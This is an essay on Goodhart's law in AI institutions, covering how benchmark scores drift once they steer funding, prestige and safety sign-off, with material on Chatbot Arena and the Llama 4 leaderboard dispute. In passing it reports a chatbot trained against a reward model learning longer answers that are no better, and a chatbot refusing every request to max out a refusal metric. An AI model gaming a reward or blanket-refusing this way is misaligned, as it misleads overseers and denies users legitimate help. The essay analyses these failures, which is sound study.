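# Goodhart's law in AI institutions: what happens when one metric decides funding, prestige and safety sign-off

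## What is Goodhart-style failure, and when does a metric become a decision rule?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to become a worse guide to what it stands for once people use it to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart put a version of it in a footnote about monetary policy in 1975, and writers on schools, hospitals, policing and public spending have borrowed it since. It now comes up often in discussions of artificial intelligence, where test scores affect who gets money and credit and which systems reach the public.

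MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam for language models, with questions on subjects from law to physics, and each model's score is a single percentage. The team that builds a model can use the score to check whether a change to the training helped. The company can print it in a launch announcement beside a rival's. An official who has never used the model may then take the same score as evidence that the model is fit for a public service. In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes the dispute that follows. Policy researchers object that such a score certifies almost nothing about real settings, and machine-learning researchers answer that tests like this have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they have different uses of the score in mind.

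The MMLU percentage is a proxy metric, a number that stands in for something harder to observe. That harder-to-observe thing is the target quality, which is broad knowledge in this case and coding ability or a low risk of catastrophe in others. A decision rule is a practice by which a metric's value settles an outcome such as a grant, a rank or a release. Many decision rules are unwritten. A conference's reviewers follow one if they reject every paper whose method fails to beat the current best score, whatever the call for papers says.

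Drift occurs when the link between a metric and its target quality weakens over time. It is hard to detect from the metric alone, because the score can rise whether or not the quality does. Detecting it usually takes an audit measure, a second measure of the same target quality that no reward depends on.

Gaming a metric means raising or lowering it without a matching change in the target quality. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska, two Oxford researchers on public administration, use a narrower definition, in which gaming goes against the spirit of a rule without clearly breaking the law. They distinguish it from outright fabrication, much as tax avoidance is distinguished from tax evasion. Their classic case is a Soviet cartoon of a nail factory that meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail, which is real and breaks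 no rule. The wider definition is more practical for AI scores, because an outsider who sees a suspiciously high score often cannot tell whether it came from a generous reading of the test's rules or was made up. People in AI also disagree about what counts as gaming, as Hood and Piotrowska would expect.

Drift can happen without gaming. A developer that trains its model heavily on exam-style questions is not cheating, as Koyejo notes, but its score is no longer fairly comparable to that of a developer that trained less on them.

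A Goodhart-style failure occurs when a metric drifts away from the quality it is meant to measure because decisions depend on the metric. A test that never measured that quality well is a bad test, and showing that requires separate evidence.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart, one of its advisers, to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. He and a colleague found that it was fairly predictable. The amount of money people held was stably related to incomes and interest rates, under both a narrow definition of money (M1) and a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because interest rates alone could control the amount of money if the relation held.

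Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that "his" equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart put much of it down to the change of regime, after which the newly freed banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it straight back. The equation for M1 kept working. He saw a similar pattern abroad, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

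That observation prompted the footnote he wrote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. The reprint of the conference paper in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience of the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". The footnote circulates in several wordings. In the usual one, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Hood and Piotrowska quote it with "start to" instead of "tend to", and in his 1997 recollection Goodhart dropped the hedge and wrote "will collapse". He also called the remark jocular and seemed a little annoyed that it had become the only memorable thing about his work.

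The original evidence was thin because it came from a handful of countries in a few disturbed years. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports some later support. In a 1985 comparison of developed economies, Andersen found that the targeted measure of money in each country behaved differently from the untargeted ones. That is a much weaker result than the "collapse" described by Goodhart's law.

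In 1976 the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who came to the problem from evaluating social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws", "at least for the U.S. scene". The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the figures becomes. The indicator also becomes more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track. He took an example from fieldwork on police departments, whose superiors judged them by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the fieldworker believed that some confessed to burglaries they had not committed. The confessions raised the clearance rate but led courts to hand out the wrong sentences.

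Campbell's evidence was mostly American and, he admitted, mostly anecdotal. But he thought the problem might be universal and pointed to the many studies of the harm that production targets did in Soviet factories. The census and the cost-of-living index seemed to him relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the spread of auditing in British universities. She was following the accounting scholar Hoskin (1996), who had attached Goodhart's name to much the same idea. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student. Hoskin had a reservation about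 the law even as he popularised it. Put this way, it implies that measures are harmless until somebody turns them into targets, and he thought this might obscure why institutions began holding people to account by numbers.

The three statements make different claims, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart was writing about a relationship between quantities, and in his case a prediction fails. This doesn't require cheating; banks competing for deposits were enough to cause it. Campbell adds damage to the activity itself, which can occur while the figures stay accurate. He mentions an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, though every recorded placement was real. Strathern's claim is about whether a measure remains informative, and a measure can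 stop being informative because people do well. If almost every student earns an upper second, the degree class hardly distinguishes between them.

Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's claims require different evidence when applied to AI. To show the collapse Goodhart described, a critic needs an audit measure that no longer tracks the score. Supporting Campbell's charge requires evidence about how laboratories spend their effort. A test on which every leading model scores 98 per cent already supports Strathern's claim, even if no one misbehaved, because it can't distinguish between those models.

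### Benchmarks, leaderboards and thresholds

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by these scores, or sometimes by the votes of users who compare two systems' answers. Koyejo complains that people use "benchmark" to mean the tasks, the scoring rule, the public comparison or even a pass mark, and says this causes some of the disagreement about benchmarks.

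One common fault is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous quantities of web text, which can include published tests. Campbell described a similar case in Texarkana, where firms paid according to pupils' test-score gains taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test.

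A test is saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems or rules anything out. Koyejo cites a 2026 count by Akhtar and colleagues in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the most advanced models. This is a nuisance for someone choosing between two coding assistants, but it is more serious when a developer has been arguing that its model is safe because the model fails a test of some dangerous skill. Once models pass that test, the developer can no longer make that argument, even though a pass may not prove that the model could do harm outside the test.

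Such arguments belong to a developer's safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do about the results. Many frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testing for this directly would be unacceptably risky, so the developer relies on proxy metrics such as question sets, simulated tasks and trials with volunteers. Safety sign-off is the decision that a model is safe enough to train further, deploy or release.

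### Money, prestige and release

A metric can help investors, grant-making bodies and corporate customers allocate money, and help managers inside a laboratory divide computing time among projects. These people mostly want to know which of several options is better.

Conference reviewers, journalists, leaderboard operators and engineers choosing an employer each confer a little prestige, and none of them is responsible for the total. Again, they look mainly at rank.

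Fewer people decide whether to release a model. The decision generally lies with the developer's own leadership, which relies on evidence from its staff and sometimes from outside testers, and with a regulator where the law provides for one. So the organisation that judges the score often stands to gain from the release. Whoever decides also needs the score to show how safe the model is, not just whether it is safer than a rival's, because both could be dangerous.

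A heavily used benchmark can still rank models correctly even when their scores don't carry over to new data. Recht and colleagues (2019), whom Koyejo cites, built a fresh test set for ImageNet, a long-used benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. This is good evidence, but it covers only one kind of stress, a new and harder set of similar pictures, and Koyejo calls it a proof of possibility. Contamination, or training aimed at the test by only some developers, could still change the order.

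Mistakes also affect different people depending on how a score is used. A team that misreads a score during development wastes a training run, but the same mistake at release puts users at risk who had no part in the measurement. A company buying a product can run a pilot first. Koyejo points out that a regulator has less opportunity to do so and must often rely on standardised evidence before the system is in use, from firms with strong reason to optimise against whatever threshold the rule sets. His main worry is migration, where somebody takes a number produced for one of these purposes and uses it for another without checking that it is good enough.

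### When a score replaces judgment

A score informs judgment when decision-makers weigh it with other things they know and may decide against it, but it replaces judgment when crossing a threshold changes the outcome regardless of what else they know. Interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025, again as cited by Koyejo) suggest that many practitioners use benchmarks to inform their judgment rather than replace it. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

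British monetary policy provides an example of both. After the breakdown of the early 1970s, Goodhart would not recommend basing policy solely on a monetary target, though he thought an indicative forecast of money growth was useful. The government elected in 1979 wanted something firmer. The Bank warned that the link between £M3 and national income was too unreliable for this, but ministers published numerical targets without caveats to make the policy look credible. £M3 then rose by nearly 5 per cent in one month of 1980, after the removal of a control on bank deposits, but incomes did not rise to match.

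Even this target did not fully replace judgment. Goodhart recalls that the tone of the discussion changed abruptly when officials explained that hitting the target would mean raising interest rates even further. A published rule may constrain decisions less than it appears to, and an unwritten habit can constrain them more, as the reviewers in the earlier example show. Whether a metric is a decision rule therefore depends on what people do when it conflicts with their other evidence.

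### Freezing, revising and public challenge

Once people suspect drift, they can respond in three broad ways. One is to freeze the metric, which means keeping it and its scoring rule unchanged while decisions still depend on it. People may do this deliberately, for instance to keep this year's results comparable with last year's, or it may happen because nobody gets round to doing anything else. If decisions no longer depend on the metric, it is retired rather than frozen.

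Revising a metric means changing its content, scoring or threshold, or replacing it with another metric for the same decision. The British government did this in the early 1980s when it stopped relying on £M3 and moved to several narrow and broad measures of money. An AI developer also revises a metric if it keeps every test question the same but raises the score at which stronger safeguards apply.

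A public challenge is published evidence or organised refusal that disputes whether a metric is fit for the decisions it governs. A paper showing that software can score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks would count, as would a group of institutions that together stop supplying data to a ranking. An internal warning does not count, even if it is well founded. The challenger does not have to control the metric or propose a better one, and the people who control it may respond by revising it or leaving it unchanged.

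## Why does a metric drift from its goal once decisions depend on it?

The right response to a drifting metric depends partly on why it drifts. If scores contain a lot of luck, a longer test may help, but it does nothing about a laboratory that has moved its engineers from safety work to preparing for the test.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "regulator" to mean anyone who has a goal, cannot observe it directly, and so accepts whatever scores above some cut-off on a metric. They distinguish four ways the relation between metric and goal can then fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

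The regressional kind comes from luck. Suppose a foundation gives a grant to whichever of fifty laboratories scores highest on a test. The winner is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so its later work will tend to disappoint. For example, let the score equal quality plus noise, where the two are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a laboratory that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2.

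In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the variance of quality and divided by the variance of the score. If the test were just as noisy but the laboratories were more alike, the variance of quality might be only a quarter of the variance of the noise. The multiplier would then fall from a half to a fifth, and the same score of 4 would imply an expected quality of 0.8, because a larger share of the variation in scores would come from noise.

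Choosing the top scorer is still the best the foundation can do, because expected quality rises with the score, but it would be wrong to expect a quality of 4. This error matters more when the decision depends on an absolute level of quality. If a regulator needs a quality of 3 and accepts any model that scores at least 3, most of the models that only just pass will have a quality below 3.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes" and shrink each score towards the average. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because shrinking the scores corrects the foundation's expectations but doesn't show which high scorers were lucky.

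People can also exploit random error in test scores. If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above the variants' true score. Critics have complained about this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, where they say some companies tested many variants privately and published only the best result.

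In the extremal kind, a relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, a company might rate its chatbots by the share of dangerous requests they refuse. Among ordinary chatbots, a higher share may well go with better judgment, but a chatbot that refuses every request scores 100 per cent without having any judgment. Sometimes the cause is a formula that was only approximately right, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and sometimes the world itself works differently at the extreme. In both cases, data from the ordinary range may give little warning, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate.

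Causal failures occur when somebody acts on a correlation without knowing what produces it. A ministry might notice that laboratories with long safety reports have fewer accidents, and make long reports compulsory. If careful staff caused both, the reports will get longer but the number of accidents will stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine-learning example. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which is software that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If informative answers also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training a chatbot to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

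The adversarial kind involves other people with their own goals. Some react to a metric without encouragement from the regulator, while others respond to a reward the regulator has attached to it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after the story that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. They say only that this supposedly happened. Campbell's police officers, who let burglars trade extra confessions for lighter sentences, are a better-documented example.

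The four kinds often occur together, and they don't correspond neatly to the older laws. Goodhart's equation for broad money contained noise from the start, but it probably broke because of the Bank's own reform and the banks' response to it, which makes the failure causal with an adversarial element. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, objects that the regressional kind doesn't feel like what the original law was about and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful.

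The objection about regressional Goodhart seems right for institutions. The test was noisy before anyone used it, and picking a winner does not weaken the link between score and quality across the whole field. So the luck in a winner's score isn't drift, although it can easily look like it. A critic who retests last year's top model and finds a lower score has to rule out luck before blaming the developer.

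The complaint about "adversarial" is also reasonable. The category includes both a teacher who hands out the answers and one who honestly spends more time on the tested subjects, and an institution would want to treat them differently. Economists have analyzed the honest case in some detail.

### Effort follows the measure

Economic theory before Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) implied that employers should tie pay to results wherever they could measure them, yet many employers paid fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained that most jobs consist of several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A bonus therefore affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work.

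Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating, but their theory does not depend on cheating.

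In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. The model usually assumes that the burden on the worker depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it among tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive should be on the one the employer can measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when a good, objective measure of one task is available. A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus.

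Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of effort to divide between work that a benchmark measures and work that it doesn't. Its score equals its measured effort. The value of its product is the square root of measured effort times unmeasured effort, so each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other.

| Measured effort (score) | Unmeasured effort | Value | Change in score | Change in value |
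|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | | |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 | +20% | −2% |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 | +40% | −8% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 | +80% | −40% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | +100% | −100% |

By moving from an even split to 9 and 1, the laboratory raises its score by 80 per cent and cuts the value of its work by 40 per cent. Moving the first unit barely reduces that value, but moving the last would destroy all that remained. A mild distortion may therefore be acceptable in exchange for a useful number. But the score rises by the same amount at every step, so somebody who sees only the score can't tell a nearly harmless step from a ruinous one.

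These results depend on the formula. If value were the sum of the two kinds of effort, the laboratory could shift any amount from one to the other without loss. Total effort could also rise above 10. Suppose the laboratory had been working below its capacity, and competition for the top score pushes it to 10 units of measured effort and 4 of unmeasured effort. The balance is worse than before, but value rises to 6.3, 26 per cent higher than at the start. Supporters of performance pay for teachers were hoping for essentially this effect. Evidence that a metric has skewed effort therefore does not by itself show that the metric has done harm.

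Besides weakening the incentive, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A laboratory might similarly set up a safety-testing team whose budget doesn't depend on benchmark results. This helps only if the tasks can be separated. If a model's safety depends on choices its engineers make every day during training, a separate team can test the result but can't make up for effort the engineers didn't put in.

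Truong, Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*. They assume that the evaluator knows about only some of the tasks that matter to the public. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing from improving its model on any others, even if no test question ever leaks. The paper proves that for any incomplete list, there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. It doesn't establish how far short the developer's choice usually falls.

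As a remedy, Truong and colleagues suggest drawing the test tasks at random and keeping them private. The developer must then prepare for everything it thinks might come up, possibly including tasks that the evaluator has never heard of. If the developer's guess matches what society needs, its best response is also the best one for society. Over repeated rounds, however, the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask and can specialise again. The evaluator can slow this by using fewer tasks each time, but that makes the scores noisier and the ranking less stable. They conclude that secrecy isn't enough in the long run, and that the evaluator has to keep finding new kinds of task.

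### Giving a score less weight

Someone who must use a manipulable score can also choose how much weight to give it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a decision-maker who allocates something people want, such as a scholarship or a high place in search results, and wants each person's allocation to match their true quality. The decision-maker uses past data to estimate how well scores predict quality, and sets a rule based on that estimate. But the data date from before people had a reason to game the score, so the estimate becomes wrong once the rule is in force and they start gaming it. The decision-maker can estimate again and lower the weight on the score, after which people game it less, and so on until the weight matches the behaviour it produces.

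Most people would stop there. Frankel and Kartik show that the decision-maker can do better by committing to a weight that is lower still.

In their model, a person's score is their true quality plus an amount of gaming. That amount equals the weight on the score multiplied by the person's gaming ability and by a number that captures how high the stakes are or how easy the score is to manipulate. In their main numerical example, that number is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally. Someone who expected no gaming would give the score a weight of 1. Repeated adjustment settles at a weight of about 0.68, while the best weight is about 0.59.

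At 0.68, the rule fits the data as well as it can, so a small reduction makes the fit only negligibly worse. Even that small reduction makes gaming less worthwhile, so everyone's score becomes a better guide to quality. Below 0.59, the decision-maker discards too much information for the reduction in gaming to be worth it.

Under their formula, with the decision-maker free to adjust the general level of allocations, the average squared error in this example is 1.00 at a weight of 1, about 0.32 at 0.68 and about 0.29 at 0.59. Ignoring the score also gives an error of 1.00, so taking a gamed score at face value is no better here than having no score. Most of the improvement comes from recognising that people respond to the score, which lowers the weight from 1 to 0.68. Lowering it further to 0.59 removes only about 9 per cent of the remaining error. Frankel and Kartik show that this last step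 can help far more when the best gamers tend to have the lowest quality, as might happen with sellers who buy fake reviews and also cut corners on their products.

The lower weight is hard to stick to. When the decision-maker uses 0.59, people game less, and the new data would justify a weight of about 0.74. Any analyst reading those data in good faith would recommend relying more on the score, and the gaming would return. Competition also makes restraint harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of colleges and admissions tests. It seems likely to hold for AI investors too, since one investor who discounts benchmark results does little to change what laboratories work on, though a regulator or a very large customer has a better chance of changing it.

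The result assumes that gaming is pure waste and that people differ in how much of it they do. If everyone inflated their score equally, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation. The result also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about accuracy. If she also wants people to work for the score, as a school might want its pupils to study for an exam, a higher weight on the score may be better.

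The conclusion also reverses if gaming ability makes up a large enough share of what she wants to match. The threshold is about 38 per cent when the stakes are as in the main example and the two traits are uncorrelated. The model covers only allocations that rise smoothly with the score. A release decision is usually yes or no, so the advice to use a lower weight does not carry over directly to safety sign-off.

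### When the measure becomes the goal

Everyone in the accounts so far knows the difference between the score and the goal it stands for. The neglectful worker knows that the other tasks matter but has no financial reason to do them. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied managers who lose sight of this difference, which they called surrogation. For instance, a manager whose job is to make customers happy may begin to treat the satisfaction survey score as if it were their happiness.

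According to a theory in psychology, people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. Researchers used this theory to predict when managers would be prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy itself. They expected managers to be most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure, and less prone when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. Two experiments supported these predictions. Paul Black and colleagues later found that managers can slip into surrogation simply because the firm shows them a measure, even if their pay doesn't depend on it.

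The usual remedies for gaming fit surrogation poorly because they assume that somebody is pursuing their own interest at the expense of the goal. Changing the bonus may have little effect on a manager who sincerely believes that the number is the goal. Surrogation could also stop the people best placed to detect drift from looking for it. If a laboratory's safety team comes to understand "safe" as "below the threshold", its members have no reason to look for dangers that the test misses, and they won't feel that they are hiding anything.

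That last step is an inference, because the experiments concerned business managers and corporate strategy, and AI laboratories may differ. Researchers who build tests have more reason than most to remember what the tests leave out, but they also see the numbers every day. Paying people on several measures of the same quality made surrogation less common in the experiments, but a laboratory that tracks one number for coding, another for honesty and a third for biological risk has only one measure of each.

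### When drift should be mild

These mechanisms explain how drift can happen, but none implies that it must be severe. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the danger depends on the stakes, or the ease of manipulation, multiplied by how much people differ in gaming ability and divided by how much they differ in true quality. As this ratio approaches zero, the best weight to put on scores returns to 1, and the decision-maker can take them at face value. Low stakes and difficult gaming therefore have the same effect. This may partly answer Campbell's question about why the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to corruption. A shopkeeper would have to sacrifice real sales to misstate the price level, and would gain almost nothing by it.

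Drift should also be mild when people need the target quality to game the score. Frankel and Kartik point to a standard result in the economics of signalling, where people of higher quality find it easier to raise their score a little further. Everyone may then spend too much effort on the score, but it still sorts people perfectly, because nobody of lower quality finds it worthwhile to keep up. A programming test might come close to this if the only practical way to pass more of it were to write software that works. The score would then remain informative even with developers working hard to raise it, at least until the test was saturated.

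Frequent checking also helps keep a metric close to its goal. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a scientific conference where reviewers can properly verify only some papers and judge the others by proxies, such as small gains on a benchmark. In the model, full verification makes scores match scientific value exactly, however poor the proxies are. If errors in the proxies vary as much as true value does, the correlation between score and value falls to 0.89 when reviewers verify half the papers and to 0.71 when they verify none. The formula somewhat overstates the correlation under partial verification, because it blends verification and proxy within every score. If reviewers instead verified half the papers and relied on proxies for the rest, the correlation would be about 0.82.

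Authors in this model also choose between doing sound research and making their papers look good. As verification becomes rarer, or as AI tools make it easier to look good, they shift their effort towards appearances. Past a certain point they stop putting any effort into soundness. You et al. call this collapse the "default structural destiny" of peer review, but they assume that the number of claims grows exponentially while the capacity to check them stays fixed. They also recommend using AI to do more of the checking, which would make that assumption false if it worked.

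The last condition is the shape of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same set-up as the regressional example, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error follows a bell curve. The error can instead follow a power law, a distribution in which enormous values are rare but not vanishingly so. If its tail is also thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores, so choosing a higher score there tends to mean choosing something worse.

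Suppose the quality of AI models follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test is exact except that one model in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring software that adds 10 points. A model that scores 3 is almost certainly excellent, because a buggy score of 3 would require a quality of −7, which practically never occurs. A model that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary one that triggered the bug, because a quality of 10 practically never occurs either. The test is nearly perfect over most of its range, but its highest scores go to ordinary models. This can't happen when the errors also follow a bell curve, because a huge error is then as improbable as a huge quality, and a very high score most likely comes from a good deal of both.

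How badly a metric fails once it becomes a target therefore depends on its errors and on how far into the tail the selection goes, so it is too strong to say that every metric fails. A customer choosing among a dozen models rarely selects far enough into the tail for extreme errors to dominate, but a training process that makes millions of small adjustments to raise a score may well do so. Many benchmark scores are percentages, which cannot have an unlimited tail, but a bug that gives an ordinary model 100 per cent does much the same damage. The simple analysis also assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is often untrue. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without this assumption.

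Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, interpret the mathematical results much more pessimistically. They argue that the conditions for a mild outcome are narrow, that real errors are unlikely to meet them, and that the strong form of the law is plausibly the default when developers optimise a general-purpose AI system very hard. Because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, they want to limit such optimisation.

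Their claim about the default concerns extreme optimisation pressure and doesn't transfer easily to a funding committee or a leaderboard, but their point about the breaking point does. People have observed the tail of the errors least, and a thousand ordinary scores that agree well with an audit measure are very little evidence about a score higher than all of them. An institution that wants to know which case it is in would do better to recheck its highest scorers than a random sample.

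## How does one score come to steer funding and prestige in AI?

A laboratory can use the same benchmark score to impress conference reviewers, journalists, investors and job applicants. The score can therefore bring the laboratory both prestige and money, even though nobody decided that it should.

### From best result to reward

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) traces AI research's reliance on benchmark scores back to about 1987. Before then, researchers had rival theories of intelligence and no shared way of telling which worked better, and the field went through cycles of hype and disappointment. Major funders, most notably the American defence research agency DARPA, then pushed the field towards common datasets, held-back test data and automatic scoring. This let funders compare methods without choosing between the theories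 behind them.

This also made it easy for reviewers to reward a new best score. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage, because a new method must compete with established ones that have had years of tuning. One of their examples is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which later became a standard way of generating images. The paper did not claim better results than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, so reviewers evidently did not always insist on better scores, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Machine translation is a more worrying case. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but an older statistical approach dominated until the 2010s. It is unclear how much benchmarks contributed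 to the delay, since the neural approach also lacked the computing power and data it later had.

Companies put the same scores in their launch announcements. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI, announcing its o3 model in December 2024, advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. OpenAI had funded the test and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until the announcement. OpenAI had also promised not to train the model on the test, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft think this kind of deal invalidates the evaluation, though they don't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

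There is less evidence on what a high rank is worth. Branford and Kraft argue that winning laboratories gain praise, downloads, citations and trust, but they do not measure these gains. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, as "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles", and The Next Web (2026) calls it the "de facto scorecard" for the most advanced models. These are journalists' impressions, as are most accounts of investors using other measures, such as METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete. There is little evidence on whether rank helps laboratories hire, though it is plausible that engineers prefer to work for the leader.

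Lotfi and colleagues cite several large studies to support their argument. Klinger and colleagues found that AI research has concentrated on narrower themes in recent years. Wu and colleagues found, in 65 million papers and patents, that small teams more often disrupt a field while large teams develop existing ideas. Both findings fit the view that benchmarks favor big laboratories and familiar methods, but neither study separates the effect of benchmarks from other possible causes, such as the rising cost of computing.

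It is hard to measure how much a high rank itself helps a company, because a better model would attract money even without a published ranking, and money also buys the computing power to build better models. A good study would compare models of equal quality whose ranks differ by luck, as the Arena case shows they often do, and check whether the higher-ranked ones attracted more users, investment or job applicants.

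### The case for a shared test

Critics of benchmarks mostly accept that the field gained a lot from them. Lotfi and colleagues call benchmarking "an unusually effective epistemic choice" because it made results comparable across laboratories and helped a growing field coordinate. They also cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits fast progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition. A researcher can change one part of somebody else's method and find out the same day whether the change helped.

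A shared test can also help outsiders. Without one, funders and customers have to rely more on reputation, and an unknown team has no easy way to show that its model is better than a famous one. Chatbot Arena limits the influence of reputation more than most tests do, because voters don't know which company's model they are judging. But outsiders benefit only if everyone competes on similar terms, and Arena's critics dispute that they do.

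### How Arena turns votes into a rating

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs the site.

Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games, because some models face stronger opponents than others, which makes raw win counts misleading. The method gives each AI model a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If model A has strength 4 and model B has strength 2, A should beat B two-thirds of the time. If model C has strength 1, B should also beat C two-thirds of the time, and A should beat C 80 per cent of the time, even if A and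 C never meet. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and converts them to a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

This works only if the votes are a fair sample, voters keep asking for similar things, and some chain of contests connects every pair of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena broke the first condition and put the other two at risk.

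### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Their paper came out in April 2025, the same month as a public row over Meta's Llama 4. An "experimental" version of the model reached second place on Arena that month, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users then noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that had done well in the votes. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

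Singh and colleagues analysed about two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began asking questions in November 2024, after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies tested many versions of a model on Arena under false names and published only the result they liked. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. It found none from academic laboratories. Private testing was common, though. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* lists more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside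 just over 400 public models.

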